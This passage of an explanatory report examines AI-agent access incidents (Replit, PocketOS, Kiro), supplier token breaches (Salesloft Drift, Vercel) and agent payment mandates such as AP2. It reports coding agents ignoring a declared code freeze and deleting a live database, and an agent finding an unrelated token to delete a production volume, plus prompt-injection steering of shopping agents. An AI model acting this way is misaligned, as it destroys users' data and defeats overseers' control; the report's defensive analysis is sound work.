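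The Stack also doubts that such a hastily built project should be called "production". For the purposes of access, the records were live data, but few people depended on them yet. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* quotes Lemkin as writing that two to four weeks later, in commercial use, "it might have been much worse".

### Eleven warnings in capital letters

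Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Software companies normally enforce a freeze by locking the code repository or withdrawing permission to deploy, so a programmer who forgets about it gets an error message.

Lemkin declared the freeze only in his conversation with the agent, so the database server didn't enforce it. After eleven warnings, the agent's connection string still gave it the same access to the database. Changing the database password or switching the agent to a read-only account would have enforced the freeze by making the agent's script fail.

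Lemkin couldn't easily have done this, because Replit managed the connection for him. SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". An enforced freeze would also stop the agent from repairing anything. Lemkin wanted to keep discussing the application without changing it. Replit responded with a planning mode, in which the user and the agent talk without changing code. SaaStr doubted that this was a real freeze, presumably because the user has to leave the mode to get any work done, and the agent can then change code again.

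### What Replit changed

Masad said that Replit had begun separating development from production databases that weekend. The separation was in beta by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production* describes the current arrangement, in which `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. The agent can't modify the production database. It can usually read production data, but only through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

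This change removes the write access that Lemkin had tried to suspend through instructions. Even an agent that ignored every instruction would have no ordinary connection through which to delete the live records. It can still read them, so the change does little to keep customers' data confidential.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to production. If the agent has deleted a column in development, the user's approval deletes it in production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, but the user has to read the flags. If she doesn't confirm that a table was renamed, Replit treats the old table as unwanted and drops its data.

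The separation also covers only the databases that Replit manages. If a user has stored a connection string for an outside database, the application may use that database instead. Some users wanted the old arrangement back. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one called the separation "a little annoying" during rapid development, and another explained how to point the published application at the development database again.

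Replit took longer to end an older kind of database sharing, between an application and its forks. A fork is a copy that someone makes to develop further. Under the old system, it included the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so both applications and their published versions used the same database. An agent working on the fork could therefore have changed the original's live data, even if the person who forked it wanted only the code. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

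### PocketOS: a token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

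By his account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names at Railway, its hosting company. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to be the production one. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. One of the incidents in Anthropic's log also began with an authentication error and a search for other credentials.

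PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on the request, the stored token and the immediate deletion, and adds that Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all and that each was "effectively root", meaning that it gave complete control. He says that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment, and that PocketOS had one of the broadest kind. He concedes that the set-up screen didn't make the choice obvious.

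Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is doubtful. If the domain names belonged to PocketOS's live service, the narrowest token that could manage them would have been one limited to the production environment, and by his description it would still have covered the production volume. The token should have been limited by operation, so that it could change domains and nothing else. The closest option he lists is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

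Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Railway knew about the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. By that answer, PocketOS's data should have been unrecoverable. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster and that the API had only made the backups look unavailable, but he doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

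Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also take effect only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent can't "go rogue" with it. But connecting the server doesn't remove an old token from the disk, so an agent with shell access could still find the token and send its own request, as Cursor's agent did.

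PocketOS had also relied on written rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent arguably broke the spirit of the rule but not its text. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives its model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He doesn't mention whether Cursor showed anyone a permission prompt before the agent sent the request, or whether a saved rule had made one unnecessary.

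### Kiro and the misconfigured role

In the third incident, in mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one region lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. According to a summary of the report in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

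Amazon replied the next day in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It attributed the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes Amazon as saying the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

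In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change or describe what the change was, so the detail about deleting and recreating the environment comes only from unnamed employees. They are also the source for the newspaper's report of a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

The missing control in Amazon's December incident was a second person's approval. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum copy of passages from the newspaper's article, says that employees treated AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. Engineers would normally get a colleague's approval before such a change, but in this case they hadn't required it. Amazon also said in the article that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Getting a colleague's approval seems to have been a custom, like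 Lemkin's freeze, until Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the incident.

### Which controls would have worked

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant behind the action | The live database's connection string in the agent's sessions | An account-wide token in a file the agent could read | An engineer's role with too many permissions |
| Who made it | Replit, by default | PocketOS, through a Railway set-up screen that didn't make the scope clear | The engineer, and whoever configured the role |
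| What would have stopped it | Separate databases with separate credentials | A token limited to domain operations | A narrower role, or a compulsory second approval |
| What would have limited the damage | Checkpoints, which did | Delayed deletion; backups under another credential | Unclear from the public accounts |

Unlike Replit's customers, PocketOS had a separate environment for development work, but this didn't help because the token worked in both environments. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may or may not be how the model arrived at the command, but the guess would have done no harm if the agent could only have used a staging credential.

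Delayed deletion is a good remedy for the PocketOS case but would have done little for Lemkin. Railway's 48-hour delay applies when someone deletes a volume. An agent that empties the tables inside a database leaves the volume in place, so it doesn't trigger the delay. Similarly, according to Replit's documentation, support can restore a removed database for seven days, but restoring deleted rows or tables is a separate procedure. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and even a deletion that can be undone interrupts a rental company with customers at the counter.

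Backups protect against both kinds of loss if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. As far as Crane could tell on the day, PocketOS's token could delete both. He also asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent can type a name. His other examples, a text message or an email to a person, would work better, as long as the agent can't read that person's mail.

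### The model or the permissions

Amazon blames access control for the Kiro incident. Lemkin mostly blamed the agent, and asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and put off the question of the model's own responsibility. Each had something at stake. Amazon sells both Kiro and the access controls. Crane wrote as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers and didn't yet know he would get his data back.

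In each case, the action would have failed if the agent hadn't had permission, whatever the model proposed. Access control is therefore the more dependable remedy, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the model. PocketOS's agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. A more cautious model might have stopped and asked first.

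Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the same interruption, but not every tool was equally likely to. If PocketOS had used the same token only in a script for updating domain names, the script would have run the same few lines every time, and the excess permissions would probably have gone unused for years. An engineer could have misused the token, but would have been very unlikely to delete a production volume to get past a login problem in staging. Abdelwahab similarly writes that people running a command know why they are running it. Railway could issue broad tokens without much trouble partly because scripts and people seldom tried anything else the tokens allowed.

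Judging whether agents are worse than people with the same access requires knowing how many of each hold it and how often they destroy something. The companies' accounts don't give these figures, and they can't be derived from three incidents that became news or from the agents' apologies. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of parts of the PocketOS story because some of it is the chatbot's own report. Complete logs would show which commands ran and in what order, but not how often a different model or a tired engineer would have run them.

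Replit, Railway and Amazon all responded mainly by changing what a credential or a role could do. These responses reflect what the companies could change quickly more than who was at fault. Railway could not retrain the Anthropic model that a customer was running through Cursor, but it could change its own API within a week.

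## The Salesloft Drift breach: access tokens that outlive the task

PocketOS's agent found its token in one of the company's own files. Companies also leave working tokens with their suppliers, and have much less control over how the suppliers store them. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from one supplier, Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies. Salesloft held the tokens for its AI chat assistant, Drift, which talks to visitors on a company's website and records them as possible customers.

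### What a customer granted

Drift is more useful when connected to the systems that sales staff use. The main one is usually Salesforce, an online database where companies keep contact details, deals and often support requests. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My* describes a two-way connection in which Drift sends leads, contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce and, on some plans, receives lists of accounts. An answer on a software review site, G2's *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?*, also lists read-only access to opportunities, which are sales in progress. Customers could also link Drift to Slack or to a mailbox.

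To link Salesforce to Drift, an administrator clicked "Connect Account", logged in and authorised the connection. Neither Salesloft's nor Google's statements about the breach list the scopes that Drift requested, but similar products suggest what is usual. According to Vanta's *Salesforce integration permissions*, the company's compliance software requests a scope called `api`, which allows API access to the account of whoever authorises the connection. Pylon, a customer-support product, also requests `api`, along with `refresh_token` for long-lived access and `offline_access` for background work.

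A scope like `api` doesn't separate leads from support requests. The narrower limit comes from the permissions of the Salesforce account the administrator logs in with. Drift told customers to set up an integration user, a separate account for the software. But Salesforce says many organisations usually connect such tools through a system administrator's own account, which it advises against. A tool connected that way can delete records, reset passwords and log in as any user. It can also create and assign new sets of permissions, so a chat tool could widen anyone's access, including its own.

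The account used to log in during installation can therefore matter more than anything on the consent screen. *Connecting to Salesforce* (Nielsen, 2025) advises customers of Qualified, a similar product, to create a profile with only the permissions the connection needs. Drift called the integration user's permissions one of its customers' most common problems, so administrators have the same reason to grant too many permissions as developers who write cloud policies.

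### August 2025

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the first detailed account, for Google's Threat Intelligence Group, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They date the misuse from at least 8 August to at least 18 August. According to notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* (the two sales-software companies have since merged), the intruders had access to Salesloft's code repositories from March to June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. The security firm Mandiant established this sequence for Salesloft.

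| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, by Mandiant's dating |
| 8–18 August | Thieves use Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 27–28 August | Salesforce disables the Drift connection, then every Salesloft integration |
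| 28 August | Google advises customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some integrations still switched off |

The late-August dates come from Salesforce's *Security Advisories* and Google's update. Salesforce later restored Salesloft's other integrations but kept Drift's disabled, according to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.

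Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). This figure is usually given as the number of victims, but it isn't a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers", according to BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift OAuth token*. Both descriptions can be true, since Salesforce has far more than 700 customers.

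The thieves copied records of accounts, users, opportunities and support cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic case data. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because the thieves searched the copied data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People with a technical problem sometimes paste a key into their support request. Cloudflare (2025), whose services protect and speed up websites, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen case text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. Anyone with Drift's access to Cloudflare's cases could read these tokens, although the customers who pasted them had made no decision about Drift.

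The breach is evidence about how access grants persist rather than how agents behave. The thieves sent their own requests to Salesforce without using Drift's chatbot, and none of the companies reports that Drift's model did anything wrong. A meeting scheduler without a language model would have left its customers just as exposed if it had held the same tokens.

### One supplier, many tokens

Drift has to record visitors' chats at any hour without an administrator's help, so Salesloft needed a working credential for each connected customer at all times. It had to store the tokens somewhere, since software can't renew access with a token it doesn't have. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained why it stored them in the cloud environment the thieves had entered. Salesloft also hasn't explained how well it protected the tokens or how the thieves reached them.

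An access token keeps working when the administrator who approved it is away, so a thief can use it too. A company may require a password and a phone code at login, but those checks apply only when the administrator approves the connection. One theft at a supplier therefore left hundreds of companies vulnerable, even though they had separate passwords and security teams.

The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If each has probability *p* of losing its tokens in a given year, and the losses are independent, a company with standing grants to *k* suppliers has a

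1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of at least one loss. With an invented figure of 1% per supplier, that is about 10% for ten suppliers and 26% for thirty. A connection that nobody uses adds as much to *k* as one that the company depends on.

How much a company loses depends on what each stolen token covers. A token for the whole support database was much more useful to a thief than one for Drift Email, which the same supplier also lost. Larsen and colleagues report that the Drift Email tokens opened only the mailboxes that customers had specifically linked. Elastic, a software company, found that the breach had exposed one email account and had not touched its Salesforce data.

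Holding the tokens in one place also let Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens in a single day, without waiting for hundreds of administrators. Salesloft later replaced the client keys for Drift's OAuth connections, which it says invalidated all the affected tokens. It couldn't revoke the API keys that some customers managed themselves and had used to connect other services, so those customers had to revoke each key at the service that had issued it.

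Salesloft did not know at first how far the damage went. It said in a post that the incident hadn't affected customers without the Salesforce connection. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates that post to 26 August. Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens two days later.

### The life of one grant

Cloudflare published enough detail to trace most of the history of one grant of access. It used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. For that, Drift needed to create records of those visitors and perhaps check whether they were already customers. Neither Drift's own description nor the G2 answer mentions support cases, yet the stolen credential gave access to the text of Cloudflare's. There may have been a reason, such as turning some chats into cases. Still, a reviewer on the day of installation could have checked each type of record and removed access to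 any that the chatbot didn't need. If the credential hadn't included permission to read cases, the thieves couldn't have used it to take them.

After consent, the software keeps renewing its access with the refresh token. The server checks only whether the grant is still valid. It cannot check whether the company still wants the chatbot or whether the person who approved it still works there. An expiry date on the whole grant would make someone decide again, perhaps once a year. But the chatbot would stop working if nobody saw the reminder, which is probably why few companies would choose an expiry date for a tool that brings in sales. A less disruptive option is a named owner, like the sponsor of a Microsoft agent identity, with a yearly review.

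Cloudflare was apparently still using Drift, so its grant never fell into disuse. Suppose another company's marketing team stops using the chatbot and has a web developer delete the short piece of code that puts it on the website. Salesloft still has the token. The developer may never have heard of the token, and the Salesforce administrator may not know that the chatbot is gone, so the connection can stay valid until someone disconnects it or it reaches a time limit. A grant is easiest to end at this point, because the log has no recent activity and revoking the token breaks nothing. But an unused token, like excess cloud permissions, causes no error that would prompt anyone to check.

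In Cloudflare's case, the thieves first logged in on the evening of 12 August, spent several days exploring its Salesforce account, and copied the case text on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of network addresses, and the thieves connected from others. If Cloudflare's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's credential only from the listed addresses, the thieves could not have used a stolen copy unless they worked from inside Drift's own systems. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions and advises companies not to use administrator accounts for suppliers.

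The stolen tokens were revoked on 20 August, three days after the thieves had taken the data they wanted. Cloudflare didn't learn that the breach affected it until 23 August. Two days later it disabled Drift's user account, revoked the associated client secrets and began removing Salesloft's software. The theft of one supplier's token also led Cloudflare to disconnect every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnect them one at a time, with new secrets and stricter controls.

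Cloudflare now replaces these secrets every week. About four and a half days passed between the thieves' first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of interrupting them. That assumes they had only a copy of the old secret and kept to the same pace. But the copying took just three minutes, so they could have moved faster. If they were still inside the supplier's systems, they could also have taken each new secret as it arrived. Frequent replacement works best when months pass between the theft of a credential and its first use.

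Salesloft missed another chance for a review. Its first notice, on 20 August, asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, in four steps:

1. Open the Salesforce settings in Drift.
2. Click "Disconnect".
3. Click "Connect Account".
4. Log in and authorise the connection.

The instructions didn't suggest checking what the integration user could do. An administrator who followed them would have given Salesloft the same access again that afternoon, and Mandiant later dated the intrusion there as lasting until 5 September. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing misuse, but it didn't yet know how it had lost the old tokens, and it received new ones for a week before Salesforce cut the connection.

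### Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began with an AI tool it had never bought, whereas Drift's customers had chosen to use Drift. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to Context.ai, a small company whose tool a Vercel employee used. Attackers who had broken into Context.ai took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there the employee's Vercel account. They eventually reached settings that Vercel's customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include API keys and database passwords.

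According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for AI Office Suite and "granted 'Allow All' permissions". AI Office Suite was a consumer product from June 2025 whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have permitted the grant. Vercel's bulletin is consistent with this account. It confirms that the attack came through Context.ai and identifies Context.ai's Google Workspace app, but doesn't describe the permissions. The evidence for how broad the grant was therefore comes from Context.ai, which had an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings.

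An employee trying out a slide-making tool had, in effect, made an access decision for the whole company. Vercel's administrators could have prevented this by requiring approval before anyone connected an outside app to a work account. Without that rule, they may not have known there was an access grant to review. The risk was concentrated in a single app here too. Vercel says the app's compromise potentially affected hundreds of users in many organisations.

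Context.ai had detected the break-in in March and shut down the consumer product and the cloud environment behind it. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attackers had probably taken users' tokens before the shutdown. It doesn't say whether it revoked its users' tokens when it closed the product. If it didn't, a stolen token could have kept working after the agent it was issued for was shut down.

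Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, almost six months after announcing it. It warns customers that deleting a Vercel project, or even the whole account, doesn't remove the risk, because the keys stored there may still open other systems. Customers have to replace those keys before deleting anything.

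## The Agent Payments Protocol: permission to spend

People who want an agent to shop for them can give it standing access to money by letting it use a stored payment card, much as Salesloft's customers gave Drift standing access to their records. A card number works rather like an API key. Any online shop that takes the card can charge it, and often the only fixed cap on spending is the owner's credit limit or bank balance.

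Card systems developed on the assumption that the cardholder checks the basket and presses the buy button herself. Her bank may look for unusual spending or ask her to confirm a payment on her phone, but it doesn't know what she told an agent to buy. If she asked for running shoes and the agent ordered a $900 watch, the shop would still receive valid card details.

Some banks issue virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with their own limit and expiry date. A shopper could already give her agent one with a $120 limit. That would cap her loss, but the agent could spend the money on anything, and the shop would have no evidence that she had approved the order.

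Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that evidence. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. The current version is 0.2. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

### Two mandates, open or closed

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers the goods, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to the credential provider (often a digital wallet that holds the user's card details), the merchant's payment processor and, if one is involved, the card network.

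Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase, with a final basket and price. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, which describes an earlier version, calls the record of such conditions an "Intent Mandate".

When the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. The user then sees the basket and signs the two closed mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, so the agent can't change what the user sees. AP2 acknowledges that a normal checkout page could often do the same job.

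When the user will be absent, she signs open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own cryptographic key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them but didn't have the key couldn't use them.

| Document | Signed with the user present | Signed with the user absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final basket | By the merchant | By the merchant | The merchant, against the checkout mandate |
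| Open mandates | Not needed | By the user | The merchant for goods; the payment companies for money |
| Closed mandates | By the user | By the agent | The same parties |
| Receipts | By the merchant and its payment processor | The same | Anyone settling a dispute |

The merchant can verify that the permission covers these goods at this shop, and that the basket is the one the merchant signed. The credential provider can verify the amount, the payee and the card. Both must run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

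AP2 allows the company behind the agent to sign for the user after showing her the terms and getting her consent. A merchant that accepts this signature has to trust that the company got her consent. Alternatively, the user can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, which she can use with many agents. This gives merchants better evidence of her consent, but she has to obtain the credential first.

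### Running shoes, at most 120 dollars, before Friday

Suppose a runner tells her agent on Monday, "Buy me running shoes, at most 120 dollars, before Friday." She won't be available when the agent finds them.

1. *Proposal.* AP2's standard constraints identify goods by product number, so the agent can't simply write "running shoes" in the mandate. It searches first, and proposes three models in her size from two shops.
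2. *Consent.* The trusted surface shows her the terms. She confirms them with her fingerprint, and the software signs one open checkout mandate and one open payment mandate.
3. *Waiting.* All three models cost more than $120 on Tuesday. On Wednesday one of the shops cuts a pair to $115, including delivery.
4. *Checkout.* The shop signs a basket with that pair and the total. The agent signs closed mandates that refer to the basket.
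5. *Payment check.* The runner's wallet compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. The amount, shop, card and date all fit, so it releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. *Goods check.* The shop confirms that the pair is on her list and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.
7. *Receipts.* The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which the agent keeps with the mandates.

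The main limits in her open payment mandate would look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 12000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        {"id": "shop_1", "name": "First Running Shop"},
        {"id": "shop_2", "name": "Second Running Shop"}
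      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_after": "2026-12-10T23:59:59Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

A complete mandate would also contain the agent's key, a link to the checkout mandate and an expiry time. AP2 defines the maximum in cents, although one of its examples writes a limit as `100.50`. Developers will have to agree on the unit, because software that read 12000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what she intended.

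The agent still decides which of the three pairs to buy, from which shop, and whether to take the $115 offer on Wednesday or wait for a lower price. It also chose the three models, so she depends on its judgment unless she checks the list carefully before signing.

The mandate's date limit can require payment before Friday, but it doesn't control when the shoes arrive. If the runner needs them for a race on Friday, an order placed on Thursday night would satisfy the mandate and still arrive too late. Although developers can define new constraints, such as a delivery date, a shop has to refuse any mandate with a constraint its software doesn't recognise. A more precise mandate may therefore work at fewer shops.

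Now suppose the cheapest pair costs $117 and delivery costs $8, for a total of $125. The agent could still create a closed mandate for $125, perhaps because it had concluded from a seller's page that the shoes were worth the extra money. The wallet would compare 12,500 with 12,000, return an error and release no token. The agent could then wait for a lower price or try the other shop. The shop or the wallet could also prompt the runner to approve the $125 purchase herself.

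This is the strongest part of the design. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker. A deceived agent might pay $120 for shoes that another listed shop sells for $90, but the wallet would block payment for the $900 watch.

### Duplicate orders, cancellation and running totals

The agent has two shops on its list and one open mandate, so it could try to buy a pair from each. Each purchase would be within the limit, but together they could cost her $240. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate while an earlier attempt is pending, and the ordinary code around the model is supposed to enforce this. Wallets, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Her protection against a second purchase could therefore depend on software from the company whose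 agent AP2 treats as a possible attacker. A single wallet handling both payments could easily catch the duplicate if its developers had built in the check.

Suppose instead that the runner passes a shoe shop on Wednesday, buys a pair herself and wants to cancel the task. AP2 recommends that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates and notify them about those mandates, but it leaves the design to each agent's maker. A short expiry also helps, but the runner's mandate has to last until Thursday night, whereas those in AP2's examples last an hour.

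An open mandate can also cover repeated purchases. A user could allow one payment a month, up to twelve, with a total budget of $1,000. Someone then has to add up the earlier payments, which AWS doesn't do for cloud permissions. (An agent that runs a business on a budget raises different problems, which the section on Project Vend covers.)

The running total is difficult to keep when several companies handle the purchases. In 2026 EMVCo, which manages the EMV specifications for card payments, published a draft framework that proposes shared "Intent Services". Shops, banks and networks could use these to register what a consumer had authorised and look up its current state, including cumulative budgets. Public comments on the draft closed on 30 September. A shared record could also make duplicate orders easier to detect, but its operator would learn a lot about what people plan to buy. AP2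 is designed to limit such disclosure by showing each company only the terms it needs.

### Merchant tokens, agent tokens and stablecoins

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. In its original form, a shopper approves an order in a chat application, and a payment company issues a token for that order. The token specifies one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant charges the token through its usual payment system.

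If the runner were present on Wednesday, ACP would be simpler for her. She would see the $115 total and approve it, and the agent couldn't use the resulting token at the second shop. The token doesn't list acceptable shoes, because she has already looked at the order. That makes ACP a poor fit for a task that begins on Monday and ends whenever the price falls.

Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Card networks had long replaced card numbers with tokens that work only on one phone or at one merchant. The new tokens similarly tie a card to a particular agent. The cardholder registers the card with the agent, confirms her identity and can set conditions for the card's use. The agent may then use the token for many purchases, which makes this arrangement closer to standing access than the other two.

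| | AP2 open mandate | ACP payment token | Visa and Mastercard agent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One agent, and any listed shops | One merchant | One agent |
| Amount | A range for each purchase; optionally a total budget | A maximum for the order | The cardholder's limits, where the service offers them |
| Duration | Until the purchase or the expiry time; longer for repeat purchases | Until the purchase or the expiry time | Potentially many purchases, until someone cancels it or it expires |
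| Revocation | Through whatever controls the agent's maker provides | Through the platform or payment company that issued it | Through the bank or network, without replacing the card |

A purchase can combine these designs. Under AP2, the wallet may send the payment mandate to a card network and receive a limited token in return. The mandate would record what the runner wanted, and the token would be used to pay. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for a single protocol to win.

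The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, suits payments of a few cents, for which card fees would be too high. It uses stablecoins, digital coins that usually track the value of a dollar. When an agent requests a paid file or service, the server replies with the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent's software signs a transfer for that amount and repeats the request. Each signature covers one payment, but the agent can keep signing until it reaches a limit in its wallet software or empties the wallet. The buyer also has no bank that can take the money back from the merchant, as in a card chargeback. AP2 includes sample code for x402 payments, so a mandate can limit what the agent spends on them.

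### What is in use in late 2026

The available evidence suggests that the system is still being tested, even though people already use agents to shop. On 18 November 2026 Visa extended its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and the companies that process their payments. Visa counted more than 140 participants and expected others to join throughout 2027. These are companies preparing for purchases by agents, so the figure doesn't measure how many purchases agents make, and it comes from Visa, which wants merchants to sign up.

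Mandates record what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, but merchants, card issuers and networks don't yet normally exchange those details, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo describes its framework as a basis for possible specifications, so banks can't yet build to it as a finished standard.

AP2 is also optional within the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's standard for how agents deal with shops. UCP activates mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for them. In Asia, Ant International has begun rolling out its own protocol with ten digital wallets, including Alipay and GCash, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*, which draws on the company's press release. That announcement, too, is about integration and doesn't show how much agents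 are buying.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but doesn't decide who bears the loss. AP2 leaves that to payment networks and puts the procedure for disputes outside its scope. What the evidence would show depends on the mistake:

- If the wallet approved $125 despite the $120 limit, the runner could show that it had failed to apply her terms.
- If the shop sent a different model, its own signed basket would count against it. This is an ordinary dispute about goods, with better records.
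- If the agent bought a listed pair within the limit and the runner dislikes it, the mandate would count against her. She would probably have to return the shoes.
- If a malicious page steered the agent to the most expensive listed pair, the mandate would count against her again. She might have a claim against the agent's maker, depending on its terms and on local law.

Better records can therefore hurt the user as well as help her. If she signed a mandate, the shop can produce its list of shoes, which makes it harder for her to persuade her bank that she never approved the order.

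Existing consumer law only partly settles who is liable when an agent overspends. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. A use isn't unauthorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. For debit cards, Regulation E similarly doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card to the person who made it, unless she had told her bank that the person could no longer use it. Both rules were written with people in mind. A bank could argue that the runner gave her agent authority by connecting her card, and she could answer that its authority stopped at $120. A signed limit would strengthen her answer, though courts would still have to decide whether an agent's overspending counts as unauthorised use.

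Some companies offer protection by contract. The Paypers says that Ant's protocol comes with a money-back guarantee for merchants against risks specific to agents. The guarantee may encourage shops to accept agents, but it may give shoppers no right to a refund.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: when the platform refuses

AP2 lets merchants choose to deal only with agents they trust, so a shop can refuse an agent even if its user has given it every permission she can. This conflict between user and shop is sharper when the agent works in a browser where its user is already logged in, because it can start without asking the shop for anything.

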